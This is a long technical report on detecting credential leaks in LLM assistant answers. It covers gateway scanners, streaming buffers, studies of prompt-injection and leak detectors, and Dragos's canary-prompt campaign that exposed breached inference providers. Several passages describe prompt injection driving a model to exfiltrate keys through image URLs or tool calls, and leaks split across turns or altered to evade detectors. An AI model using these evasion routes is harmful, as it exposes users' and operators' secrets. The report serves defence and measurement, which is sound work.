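Some issuers build a checksum into their keys. GitHub's tokens, for example, end in six characters that GitHub calculates from the rest. A scanner can repeat the calculation and discard any string whose ending doesn't match. If each of the six characters can be a digit or an upper- or lower-case letter, a random ending would match about once in 57 billion tries.

Verifying a key's checksum is particularly useful for scanning language model output, because models often invent keys when a user asks for sample code. An invented key can have the right prefix and length, but the model is very unlikely to get the checksum right. The check doesn't show whether a correctly formed key still works, and a real key fails it if the model has copied one character wrongly. Scanners can use the check only when the issuer includes a checksum in its keys and outsiders know how to calculate it.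 Trellix lists "No validation" for Amazon keys.

### Comparison with the organisation's own secrets

The shop knows its own secrets, so its gateway can search the answer for those exact values. The gateway can store a keyed hash of each secret, calculated with HMAC as for the marker strings, so that it doesn't become another place to steal readable secrets from. It then calculates the same hash for pieces of the answer and looks for a match.

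A secret could begin anywhere in the answer, so the gateway has to check every possible starting position. For a 40-character key and a 4,000-character answer, it computes 3,961 hashes, which takes a few milliseconds at most. Each additional secret length requires another pass through the text.

Only this method can reliably catch the shop's courier key if the key has no prefix and no identifying word beside it. A match on a long random key is almost certainly real, and the gateway can record which key it was. But changing a single character changes the whole hash, so the method misses altered copies. It also misses every secret that isn't on the list, including a key that a customer has pasted in. It works poorly for short passwords because they can match ordinary text. If the shop's password were "sunflower", the gateway would raise an alarm whenever the assistant mentioned sunflower seeds.

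### Asking the issuer

A scanner can also test the key with the service that issued it. *pleno-dlp* sends a web request with the key and treats the standard success code, 200, as confirmation that the key works. If the service returns 401 or 403, it marks the key as unverified. It reports network failures separately, so that a key isn't mistaken for an invalid one because the server was unreachable.

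A key that the service accepts is certainly a working credential, and this is the strongest evidence a scanner can obtain. A failed request is weaker evidence, because a service may return 403 for a valid key that lacks permission for that request. Keys marked "unverified" can therefore still be live. The scanner also can't test every key it finds. Testing an Amazon key requires both the identifier and the secret part, and the gateway may not be able to reach an internal system.

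The verification request takes time and puts the secret on the network again. It also uses the credential, so if the string is one of the shop's decoys, the request will set off the decoy's alarm. The shop should therefore exclude its decoys from this step. detect-secrets can also check keys over the network, and Yelp documents a setting that reports only the ones it can verify. That setting would hide every password, and every key for a service that the scanner can't query.

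### One answer through all the checks

Suppose one of the shop's engineers asks the assistant why the parcel labels aren't printing, and it replies with three lines of settings:

```
aws_access_key_id = "AKIAQ7XW3TNB5ZRM2HDC"
# the manual shows "AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE"
label_file_md5 = "9e107d9d372bb6826bd81d3542a419d6"
```

The first string is invented, but in this example it belongs to the shop. The second is the placeholder in Amazon's documentation. The third is a harmless MD5 hash, another kind of file fingerprint.

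| Check | Shop's key | Placeholder | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon pattern | match | match | no match |
| Sensitive word on the same line | "access_key" | none | none |
| Entropy, in bits per character | 4.22 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| Above the detect-secrets limits (4.5 and 3.0) | no | no | yes |
| Checksum | not available | not available | not applicable |
| Hashes of the shop's own secrets | match | no match | no match |
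| Asking Amazon | needs the secret part | needs the secret part | not applicable |

With the default limits of detect-secrets, the randomness test flags only the harmless hash. With LiteLLM's limit of 3.0 for both kinds of string, it would flag all three. CredSweeper's limit of 3.9 for 20-character strings would keep the real key and discard the placeholder, but this is partly luck. A sample finding in the Gitleaks manual, also a 20-character Amazon identifier, scores only 3.65 and would be discarded.

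The Amazon pattern matches both the real key and the placeholder. One company introducing Gitleaks ran into this, and Gitleaks' *Add example AWS access keys to allowlist* records its request for an exception. Semgrep excludes matches that contain "example", "sample", "test" or "fake", which removes the placeholder. Bifrost lets operators supply their own list of such words and advises them to keep it narrow. If the comparison ignores case, a two-letter entry would occur by chance in nearly 4% of random 40-character Base64 keys, and the scanner would silently ignore all of them.

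Only one key remains after the pattern and the exclusion, and the comparison with known secrets confirms that it belongs to the shop. The engineer can then look for its identifier among the access keys in the shop's Amazon account to see whether it is still active. A key from the model's training data would have matched the same pattern, but the gateway would have found no match among its hashes.

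### Answers that arrive in pieces

When an application streams an answer, showing it as the model writes, the key above might arrive as "AKIAQ7XW" in one piece and "3TNB5ZRM2HDC" in the next. Neither piece matches the pattern, so a scanner that checks each piece on its own would miss the key. The scanner has to hold back some text and join the pieces, as CanaryRAG does.

For a pattern with a fixed length, the amount of text to hold back is easy to calculate. An unfinished Amazon identifier can have up to 19 characters, so the scanner can't safely release the last 19 characters it has received. It must hold back one more, 20 in total, because it can't confirm that a complete key has ended until the next character arrives. It can release everything before those 20 characters, but it should keep a copy of the last character released to check the boundary at the start of the pattern.

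If the model writes 200 characters a second, holding back 20 characters delays the answer by a tenth of a second, however long the answer is. Holding back 150 characters, the longest candidate that Gitleaks' general pattern accepts, delays it by three quarters of a second. Holding back a complete answer of 2,000 characters would make the customer wait ten seconds before seeing anything. A scanner can shorten the delay by holding text only when its last few characters could be the beginning of a key.

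Tokens are harder to mask when their pattern has no maximum length. TrueFoundry describes Dropbox tokens as `sl.` followed by at least 120 characters. The scanner can raise an alert once it has matched the minimum, but it has to wait until the token ends to mask all of it.

Private keys need different handling because they are long and span many lines. A common type, the 2,048-bit RSA key, is about 1,700 characters long and takes more than eight seconds to write at the same speed. If a scanner waits for the end of the pattern, the customer could see most of the key before the scanner finds a match. But private keys normally begin with a recognisable line such as `-----BEGIN PRIVATE KEY-----`. A scanner can hold back about 40 characters to catch that line, and then stop the answer or release nothing more until the closing line. Yelp lists multi-line secrets among those detect-secrets doesn't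 catch. The tool does detect the opening line of a private key, so it can raise an alert but can't mask the rest of the key.

The products differ in how they handle streamed answers. Bifrost's *Overview* explains that the gateway holds the whole answer until the check is complete if a rule can block it. If the rule only masks secrets, Bifrost checks and releases the text in segments. If the rule only reports them, the answer isn't delayed. Portkey, another gateway, delivers the full answer first and then sends the result of the check in one extra piece. By then the customer has any key the answer contained, so the check can only serve as an alert.

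Hadrian can check a model's answer at the end, after a set number of tokens, or at every piece. Its documentation rates the last option as the safest. For secrets, that is true only if each check also includes the earlier pieces, since a single piece may contain just a few letters of a key.

An example from NVIDIA checks 200 tokens at a time and carries over 50 tokens from the previous group. It was designed for harmful content, where 50 tokens of context is enough. At the 1.1 characters per token that Rice measured for a random key, 50 tokens is about 55 characters. That would cover an Amazon identifier but not an Anthropic API key, which has more than 90 characters after its prefix. The example also sends text to the user before checking it, so the answer starts sooner. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes the same trade-off for the company's own checks and calls waiting for the complete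 answer the safe default.

For the shop, holding back a short stretch of text seems the best compromise, because its customers would hardly notice the delay. Holding the complete answer makes more sense for an application that produces long code or configuration files, since private keys are more likely to appear in them.

### What to scan besides the visible text

The web address behind a link or image can contain a secret that the customer never sees. If an injected instruction makes the model include an image whose address contains a key, the customer's browser may send the key to the outsider's server as soon as it tries to load the image. The scanner should therefore check the raw answer, including these addresses, before the application turns it into a formatted page. It also has to decode the addresses before looking for patterns, because some characters may be replaced with codes.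 For example, "/" can become "%2F", which breaks a pattern for the secret part of an Amazon key.

Scanners also need to decode other encodings before searching them. GitGuardian's *Base64 Generic high entropy secret* describes a detector that decodes Base64 text and searches the result. Betterleaks does this even for secrets encoded two or three times, according to Help Net Security's *Betterleaks*. Scanners usually can't search images. Bifrost, for example, examines only text, so it would not find a key in a screenshot.

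The arguments of tool calls need scanning as much as the answer does. If the assistant can send email, the model could put a key in the body of a message without including it in the answer to the customer. The gateway has to check the arguments before the tool runs, because it can't recall the email afterwards. The gateway should also check what the tool returns. If a file-reading tool returns a document with a password in it, masking the password then keeps it out of the model's context. Many gateways handle this traffic through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A tool that the shop's own software runs without the gateway would need its own check.

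Logs are the other place to scan, because they keep copies of everything else. A gateway can mask a key in the answer but store the original in its logs, or the checking software may itself record too much. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this second failure in its own guardrail logging, which could write API keys into logs in readable form. Bifrost has a mode that masks secrets only in its logs and in the records it exports to other monitoring tools. This protects the shop from someone who reads its logs, but the customer still receives the key in the live answer.

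### What current gateways scan by default

Bifrost, LiteLLM and TrueFoundry all offer secret scanning, but an operator who copies the examples in their manuals may scan only requests. This stops customers and employees from sending secrets to the model but doesn't catch secrets in the model's answers.

| | Bifrost | LiteLLM | TrueFoundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rules | 222 Gitleaks rules | detect-secrets, with added patterns | its own patterns and keyword rules |
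| Requests | yes, in the sample settings | yes | if the operator chooses |
| Answers | if the operator chooses | no | if the operator chooses |
| Tool calls | need a separate rule | masked in the next request | separate checks before and after the tool runs |
| Default action | block | mask | block |
| Other actions | mask or report | none documented | mask or report |
| Streamed answers | checked | not checked | not checked |

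LiteLLM's scanner runs before each call to the model and masks any secrets it finds in the request, including those in earlier tool calls and tool results. If the model's answer contains a key, the scanner can mask it only when the application sends the conversation back with the customer's next message, after the customer has already read the key. If the model puts a key in a tool call, the tool has already run by the time the call reaches the scanner in the next request.

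LiteLLM's published default list of detectors leaves out the keyword detector from detect-secrets, although a sample log on the same page shows that detector finding a key. An operator who relies on the keyword detector to catch passwords should check that it is on. LiteLLM also allows operators to run fewer detectors, in case developers complain that masking makes the model's answers worse. That is a reasonable concern with an entropy limit of 3.0, because the gateway can replace a file fingerprint with "[REDACTED]", and the model then can't help with it.

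Bifrost requires the operator to choose whether each rule scans requests, answers or both. Its sample rule for secrets scans only requests labelled as production traffic. The sample scanner settings are named "block-leaked-credentials", but they mask secrets in the logs without blocking anything. The default action is to block, so copying the sample gives weaker protection than leaving the action unset. Bifrost's rules also apply only to traffic with the model unless the operator sets their target to MCP, so tool arguments need a separate rule.

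TrueFoundry offers the widest choice of places to scan, but its gateway skips all checks on answers when the application requests streaming, according to its *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*. The company's example of scanning answers for secrets turns streaming on, so an operator who copied it would configure a scanner that never runs. The overview recommends either turning streaming off or checking the complete answer in the application after it arrives, though the second option is too late to stop the customer from seeing a key.

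Checks on requests also have a timing problem. In its default blocking mode, TrueFoundry can check a request while the model is already processing it, and it cancels the call if it finds a secret. Cancelling stops the answer, but the company that runs the model may already have received the secret. Masking is safer because the gateway finishes it before sending the request.

TrueFoundry also removes the system prompt before passing a request to its scanner, so the scanner would miss the courier key that a developer had pasted there. The shop could find that key by running a code scanner over its prompt files before each release. To check that its gateway catches keys in answers, the shop can replace the model with a small program that always returns a made-up key. The test should use the same streaming setting that customers get. Asking the real model to repeat a key would be a poor test,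 because a scanner on the request side might mask the key before the model saw it.

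## How many leaks do the detectors catch, and how many alarms are false?

A test with a made-up key shows that the gateway's scanner is running. It doesn't measure how many real leaks the scanner would catch (its recall) or how often it would flag a harmless answer (its false-positive rate). Few researchers have measured both rates for detectors that read a language model's answers. Chauhan and Revankar compared several detectors on the same attacks and harmless prompts.

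### Seven detectors on the same attacks

Chauhan and Revankar took 2,439 attack prompts from four public collections of prompt injections (TensorTrust, InjecAgent, BIPIA and AgentDojo). They removed the prompts they had used to train one of the detectors but don't say how many remained. Each attack was a single message. They tested the detectors on four open models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. They also tested closed models, using the detectors that don't need access to a model's internals. To measure false alarms, they used 1,000 harmless prompts with ordinary requests to use tools and retrieved text that contained no secrets.

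| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary text detector | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Output sanitizer | 55% | 8% | 50 ms |
| Input filter | 60% | 15% | 120 ms |
| Canary text detector with input filter | 82% | 15% | 122 ms |
| Full system without activation probe | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
| Activation probe alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| Full system | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

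The canary text detector searches the answer for planted credentials. Of the seven detectors, the output sanitizer is the closest to a secret scanner, although the paper doesn't list its rules. The input filter reads the incoming text instead of the answer. Together, the canary detector and the input filter caught 82% of the attacks. They would have caught 90% if they had never caught the same one. A canary check that takes little compute is therefore worth adding even for an operator who already filters input.

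The paper also reports a canary detection rate of 99%, but that figure comes from a separate small test and applies only when a planted credential has leaked. The 30% is a share of all attacks, so an attack counts as a miss if the model leaked a real credential instead of a planted one, changed the planted one beyond recognition, or leaked nothing. If the detector catches 99% of the planted credentials that appear, one appeared in only about 30% of the attacks.

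An output detector can't catch an attack that leaks nothing, and such attacks may be common. All 11,000 of Gakh and Bahsi's messages extracted the system prompt from GPT-3.5, but only about 2% of them worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chauhan and Revankar don't report how many of their attacks succeeded. If many failed, the 30% and 55% understate the share of real leaks that the two output detectors would catch. The comparison also favours the input filter, because the attacks it flags count as catches even if they would have failed anyway.

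The full system raises an alarm when any of its parts does, so its false-positive rate is at least as high as that of its worst part. Gakh and Bahsi's results show how much this rule matters. Rebuff also needs only one of its checks to raise an alarm, and it caught 98.1% of their attacks and flagged 3.4% of 1,000 harmless messages. Vigil, which requires its two least reliable checks to agree, caught 83.8% of the attacks and flagged no harmless messages. LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, used a single classifier that caught 99.9% of the attacks and flagged 12.7% of the harmless messages. Most of these checks scan the user's message, not the answer. The results also somewhat overstate performance, because Gakh and Bahsi improved Rebuff themselves and chose several alarm thresholds using the same messages.

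### Looking inside the model

The activation probe uses the model's internal state just before the model starts to write, rather than the answer itself. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of layers. The probe takes the activations at the end of the prompt from the last quarter of the layers. For each of these layers, it measures how far the activations are from their usual values on 500 harmless prompts. A small neural network then turns these distances into a decision.

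The probe has to use activations from the end of the prompt because these models process each token using only the text before it. If a credential comes early in the context, the activations at that point can't reflect later instructions about what to do with it.

On one set of attacks against the larger Qwen model, the probe scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.8% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.990. That requires catching at least 98% of the attacks, but the probe caught 88% of the mixed attacks in the table. Chauhan and Revankar attribute the better result to controlled conditions, since they knew where the credentials were and chose where to read the activations accordingly. They haven't tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another.

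The probe also needs the model's activations, which companies that rent out models over the internet don't normally provide. If the shop rents its model, the relevant row in the table is the one for the full system without the probe.

### Leaks spread over several answers

A model can also leak a secret a little at a time, so that no single answer contains anything recognisable. Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, with small leaks in four to eight of the turns. Searching each answer for the secret caught none of these conversations, and searching for planted credentials caught three (6%). Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, caught 12% when it judged each turn separately, with a 4% false-block rate.

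The paper's own method, NIMBUS, adds up a score over the conversation. It caught 90% with no false blocks, on average by the ninth turn. For each answer, a trained network compares the true secrets with 16 false sets and scores how much better the answer fits the true ones. One answer can score at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. NIMBUS blocks the conversation when the total reaches 10 bits, so it needs at least three answers.

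The 90% is 45 out of 50 conversations, so even for conversations of the same kind, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 79% and 96%. Chauhan and Revankar call the evidence preliminary and list several weaknesses. The score can underestimate how much information leaked. The conversations NIMBUS missed ended before the total reached the limit. The total resets with each new conversation unless the operator stores it, and the prototype doesn't check tool-call arguments, where agents often use credentials.

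In the earlier table, the full system without the probe caught 71% of single-message attacks, compared with 30% for the canary detector alone. The only other component in that system is NIMBUS, which can't block anything after one answer when its limit is 10 bits. The paper doesn't explain the 41-point difference, so the shop shouldn't rely on the 71%.

### Altered text

A search for a string or pattern can also miss text that the model has translated, paraphrased, encoded or given only in part. Chauhan and Revankar tested ten kinds of alteration. The detectors that read the answer did worse on several of them, but the activation probe's performance stayed steady because it runs before the model writes the answer.

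Gakh and Bahsi discuss comparing each answer with the whole system prompt instead of searching for a single planted word. This would catch a model that recites its instructions but leaves out the word, though it requires comparing two texts that can each exceed 3,000 characters. Like the word search, it can miss altered text, and they doubt that any detector could reverse every alteration a capable model can make. Recall measured on exact copies is therefore a fair guide for accidents and simple attacks, but it probably overstates how many leaks a detector would catch from a determined attacker.

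### Ten leaks in a million answers

Because almost every answer is harmless, a false-positive rate of 8% produces far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the shop's assistant gives a million answers a day and ten of them contain a leak. If the rates from the table hold, the output sanitizer catches five or six of the leaks (0.55 × 10) and flags about 80,000 harmless answers (0.08 × 999,990), so roughly one alarm in 14,500 is real. At one minute per alarm, checking a day's alarms would take more than 1,300 hours.

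In general, if π is the share of answers that contain a leak, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

| Detector | Real leaks caught per day | False alarms per day | Real share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary text detector | 3 | none observed in the test | unknown |
| Output sanitizer | 5.5 | 80,000 | 1 in 14,500 |
| Full system | 9.4 | 18,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

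The full system catches almost all of the leaks and has a false-positive rate of only 1.8%, but it would still raise 18,000 false alarms along with nine real ones. For half of the sanitizer's alarms to be real, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 8% to about 0.00055%. Better recall hardly helps, because even a perfect detector could add only a few real alarms.

The example depends on guesses about the false alarm rate and the number of leaks. Chauhan and Revankar chose harmless prompts that resembled the attacks' tasks, and customers' questions about parcels may cause fewer false alarms. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) searched about 83,000 real ChatGPT conversations that included code and confirmed real keys in 111, or about 1,300 per million. In 84 of the 111, the user had supplied the key. Programmers handle keys much more often than parcel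 customers do, so ten leaks in a million answers seems a reasonable guess for the shop. An assistant for programmers would have more leaks, so a larger share of its alarms would be real.

### When a test finds no false alarms

The canary detector looks much better, with three real alarms and apparently no false ones, but the test used only 1,000 harmless prompts. If the true false-positive rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 1,000 prompts would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the test can't rule out rates up to about 0.3% with the usual 95% confidence, and at a million answers a day, that rate would produce 3,000 false alarms daily. This calculation follows the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on an event's rate at about 3/n when the event doesn't occur in n trials.

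*BACGUARD* (2026) presents a filter that blocks unauthorised requests to web applications. The filter blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests, and the paper properly reports an upper limit of 0.22% on the false alarm rate along with the zero. The rule of three gives 0.17%. The paper's figure is higher because it matches the top of a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious.

For a 128-bit marker string, the earlier calculation gives the shop better evidence than the 1,000 prompts do, because it practically rules out accidental matches. Harmless repetition of the string can still cause false alarms, and how often it happens depends on the application.

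To show that a detector causes at most ten false alarms per million answers, the shop would need to run it on about 300,000 harmless answers without a false alarm. None of the published leak detector tests described here is that large, but the shop's assistant produces that many answers in about seven hours. The shop would therefore learn more about false alarms by running a new detector silently on live traffic for a day than from any of these papers.

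### Secret scanners on source code

Most accuracy studies of secret scanners test them on source code. The older ones found that scanners either missed most secrets or raised mostly false alarms. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023), GitHub's scanner had the best precision of nine tools, at 75%, but its recall was 6%. Gitleaks had a precision of 46%, and five of the nine tools had a precision below 7%.

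In *AssetHarvester* (2024), nine existing tools all had a precision below 50% and a recall below 41% on database passwords. The paper's own tool, which also searches for the database that a password opens, reached 92% precision and 90% recall. GitHub's scanner found no database passwords because it had no patterns for them. The test collection was assembled using TruffleHog and Gitleaks, so it probably lacked secrets that neither tool could find, which would make the recall figures too high.

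Since 2025, researchers have used language models to check the strings that patterns flag. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a version of Llama 3.1 on strings that patterns had already selected, and reached an F1 score of 0.985 on 1,500 real secrets and 1,500 harmless strings. A scanner that flagged every string in this set would have a precision of 50%. The even split is artificial. If only one string in 100 were real, and the model still missed about 1.5% of real secrets and flagged about 1.5% of harmless strings, its precision would fall to about 40%. The model also can't find secrets that the patterns missed.

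*Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) used older language models, including GPT-2, to turn code into numbers for a classifier. It reports a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 97.5%, compared with a recall of 80.7% for CredSweeper. Training seems essential to such results. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) only prompted three small open models to inspect 224 files, and they often flagged code that loads its secrets from a separate settings file, a standard way to keep secrets out of code. They also flagged constants such as `calendar.MONDAY` as secrets.

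Web pages are closer to what a customer receives from the shop. In *SecretSifter*, Gorijala (2026) collected 198 credentials and related values from the scripts that one organisation's 56 web applications sent to browsers. TruffleHog found 36% of them at a precision of 90%. Another scanner, SecretFinder, found 32% but raised 1,402 false alarms, for a precision of 4%. Gorijala's own tool found 80% at a precision of 87%.

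However, Gorijala developed that tool with knowledge of the same organisation's credentials. Of the 198 values, 37 were encrypted settings that only his tool could decrypt, and another 40 were identifiers that give no access on their own. When he gave the best competing scanners six extra rules for the organisation's key types, they did about as well as his tool on the unencrypted values. Having a rule for each type of key an organisation uses therefore matters more than the choice of scanner.

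### Scanners on chats and model output

When Khanmohammadi and colleagues scanned ChatGPT conversations for keys, most of the matches were false. Their patterns matched text in 1,380 conversations, but many of the matches were placeholders that the model had written for the user to replace, such as "insert_your_key". The researchers trained a classifier to remove these, which left 209 conversations. They checked those by hand and found real keys in 111. So about 8% of the conversations originally matched contained real keys, or somewhat more if the classifier discarded any that did.

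The classifier wrongly accepted only 0.24% of the placeholders in artificial examples but at least 7.7% in real conversations, a rate about 30 times as high. Its precision on the real conversations was 53%, even though the patterns had already removed nearly all of the harmless ones.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, tested scanners on text that language models had written freely. Four small open models worked one after another on 2,000 invented tasks, with access to a simulated company's files that contained 40 secrets. Without a defence, the models leaked at least one secret in 71.2% of the tasks. Tapwal and colleagues report that, with standard settings, recall was 5% for Presidio, Microsoft's detector for personal data, 7% for TruffleHog and 28% for detect-secrets. Their own system, PRISM, reached 71%. It looks for signs that the model is copying, such as unusual certainty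 about the next token, and can stop the answer before the secret is complete.

For the three scanners and PRISM, these recall figures equal the drop in the share of all tasks that leaked. With TruffleHog, for example, that share fell from 71.2% to 64.2%, a drop of 7 points. The figures can't be shares of the leaks, because PRISM left no secrets in any answer and would then have a recall of 100%. More than a quarter of the tasks didn't leak even without a defence. Among the tasks that did leak, TruffleHog prevented 10% of the leaks, detect-secrets 39% and PRISM all of them.

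Even the corrected figures understate how well the scanners would work as alarms. A task counts as a success only if no secret remains, but an alarm needs only one detected secret. The average task exposed secrets 11.52 times without a defence, 5.97 times with TruffleHog (about half as many) and 0.45 times with detect-secrets (about 96% fewer). Detect-secrets would probably have raised an alarm for most of the leaking tasks.

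Tapwal and colleagues report no false alarms for any of the methods, including a language model that judged the answers. For PRISM, this conflicts with their appendix, where they write that about 31% of the tasks without a leak received high risk scores and that PRISM masked some of the text. The experiment is useful evidence that scanners miss secrets in generated text, but it doesn't show how often they would flag or mask harmless answers.

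### Do the results on code apply to answers?

A scanner can miss even a key with a fixed prefix, depending on the text around it. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) generated keys and changed only the surrounding text. When a key appeared between the brackets of a function call without quotation marks, Gitleaks recognised only three of the nine types that it normally detects. Its rules for the other six accept a key only if one of a few characters follows it, and those characters exclude much ordinary punctuation. This could matter more in prose, where a key may come in the middle of a sentence. Bifrost's scanner uses Gitleaks rules, so its operators should test keys in full sentences as well as in code.

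Punctuation did not interfere with TruffleHog's detection, but the tool depends on finding related values together. It never detected an Amazon key identifier on its own, and always detected it when the secret part was also present. An assistant that quotes only the line containing the identifier from a settings file would reveal it without the secret part. This leak is less serious because the identifier alone doesn't give access, but the shop would still want to know about it.

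False alarms also depend on the text being scanned. Mishra's scanner raised 17 on artificial harmless examples, where Gitleaks and TruffleHog raised none. On 292,527 lines of real code, it raised 10, compared with 61 for Gitleaks and 68 for TruffleHog. Much of that reversal came from the scanner's own source code, which is full of sample keys that it ignores. In the three other projects, Mishra's scanner raised 10, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27. Mishra therefore declines to rank the tools. She also notes that each tool detected either all or none of the 40 keys of each type in the main comparison, so her 400 test keys amount to only ten independent observations.

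The false alarm rate of a prompt injection detector can vary widely with the kind of text it scans. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30% of the harmless tool results in one collection and 67% in another. These detectors look for instructions, not secrets, so the rates don't carry over to secret scanners. But an operator who had tested ProtectAI v2 only on web pages and emails would not have known how often it flags harmless tool results.

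Published results on code therefore show reasonably well which types of key a scanner knows, but they are a poor guide to its recall or false-positive rate on an assistant's answers. The shop can measure recall by putting made-up keys of every type it uses into sentences and settings like those its assistant writes. It should count the results by type of key, because testing a thousand keys of one type may reveal no more than testing one.

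## What happens when someone uses a planted credential?

When a thief tries to use a decoy credential, the alarm goes off at the service where they try it, wherever the theft took place. The decoy can therefore reveal a theft that doesn't pass through the shop's gateway, such as when someone copies prompts at the company that runs the model.

### How a decoy raises the alarm

A typical decoy is an access key for an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account that contains nothing of value. Amazon issued the key and recognises it. The owner turns on the account's log, which records the time of each request, the network address it came from and the name the requesting program reports. A single logged request is enough to trigger an alert.

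The owner can also give the key a policy that refuses every action, as *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes. The only kind of request that still succeeded was asking Amazon whose key it is. That reply helps convince a thief that the key is real, while the refusals keep the thief from running up a bill.

A decoy shows where a leak occurred only if its owner planted it in a single place. This takes care with language models, because applications often copy text to several places. If the shop put a decoy key in its system prompt, the key would reach the model's provider, the gateway's log and any other tool that stores conversations. If someone then used the key, the shop wouldn't know which copy had leaked. The shop could instead add one key to each outgoing request after the gateway has written its log, and put a different key in the log. It would also have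 to exempt the decoys from its secret scanner, which might otherwise mask them before they reached the provider.

If the courier's system rejects an invented key without telling the shop, nobody receives an alert. Unless the courier agrees to report such attempts, the shop needs bait that leads to a system it can watch itself.

| Bait | What the owner sees | A harmless cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
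| Cloud access key | a request to the cloud service | a scanner that tests the keys it finds |
| Unique web address | a visit to the page | software that opens links automatically |
| Unique host name | a lookup of the name | security software that checks names |
| Server password | a login attempt with that password | a colleague trying it out |

A used key is usually stronger evidence of misuse than an opened link, because a model with a search tool may legitimately open a link to answer the question.

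### Two million baited prompts

Dragos, an industrial security company, used this method on a large scale in 2026. From July to November, chief research officer HD Moore and his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, describes the bait as unique web links and working credentials, including AWS keys for empty accounts. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, also lists host names and passwords. Dragos could match any use of the bait to the exact prompt, model, route and privacy setting.

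The route matters because many customers send their requests through a router such as OpenRouter, a service that offers many models through one connection, rather than directly to the inference provider, the company whose computers run the model. Requests may also pass through other companies in between. Dragos put the address of an image on its own server into each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time. It also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wraps the error message it receives from the next system in its own message, so the layers show which systems the request passed through. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that Dragos traced about two thousand routes this way, several hundred of which included a system it couldn't identify.

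### Three breached providers

Attackers were stealing data from three inference providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dates from mid-July. In the largest, the attackers copied every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, which gave them a couple of hundred AWS keys. The providers were also handling real customers' requests then, so Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

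Two hundred keys among two million prompts is one in 10,000, which gives an idea of how much bait Dragos needed. If the attackers copy traffic only 1% of the time, a prompt sent at a random moment has a 1% chance of being copied. An operator would need to send about 300 prompts at random times for a 95% chance that at least one is copied (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). An operator that adds a decoy to every request would easily reach this number, at least for the provider it uses.

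The attackers tested some keys within hours. They listed the account's storage areas and searched Amazon's storage services for other secrets. They also tried to switch on the language models in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running them, and to add their own users so they could return later. The keys appeared in tens of thousands of requests to Amazon. This behaviour rules out a harmless security scanner checking whether the keys still worked.

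Dragos also drew conclusions from which keys the attackers had. Some keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attacker was copying traffic where requests arrive. In another case, someone used secrets from two providers together, almost immediately and from a single rented server, which suggests that one attacker had broken into both providers. On 1 November that attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven attack tool, but only to confirm that keys the attacker already held still worked.

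In the two smaller breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention (ZDR) flag, which means the provider shouldn't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. The flag doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside from copying them during processing. KBY Technologies thinks the attacker in the largest breach may have copied requests before the retention settings applied. That is plausible, but it rests on Dragos's reading of the pattern, and nobody has confirmed the cause.

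### Readers who didn't need to break in

Dragos also caught people who could read the prompts without breaking in. On an open marketplace for model access, some sellers offered the lowest price, turned on logging and read what customers sent. Their visits came from what looked like home internet connections. In one case, a person using a Mac in France took the passwords from two prompts and tried to log in to a server as its administrator, typing each attempt by hand. Dragos found a router that forwarded some customers' traffic to the marketplace without their knowledge. The operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

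From July to October, Dragos also sent baited prompts to the models of a Chinese AI laboratory, which it doesn't name. The laboratory's software opened the links in over half of them, according to KBY Technologies. It opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests that carried a ZDR or "no data collection" flag, so the flags made no visible difference. The same software opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American providers offering the laboratory's models.

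A link opened soon after a request may have been opened to answer it, so a later visit is better evidence that somebody kept the prompt. One of Dragos's secret links was posted in a workplace chat on Feishu 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so the person who posted all of it must have had a stored copy of the prompt. This precaution mattered because people investigating Dragos's complaint might otherwise have opened the link.

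Cornelißen mentions a similar delay at a large American provider, which opened a link more than two months after a single request to its search service. The delay shows that the provider kept the address, but a search service might do that for ordinary reasons, so it isn't evidence of theft.

### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

OpenRouter removed three providers from its service and withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) eligibility from 125 endpoints, each being one provider's connection for one model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), dated 22 November, explains that these endpoints belonged both to providers that the researchers had flagged and to others that OpenRouter removed as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven violations. OpenRouter notified all customers who might have been affected and stated that the findings showed no breach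 of its own systems.

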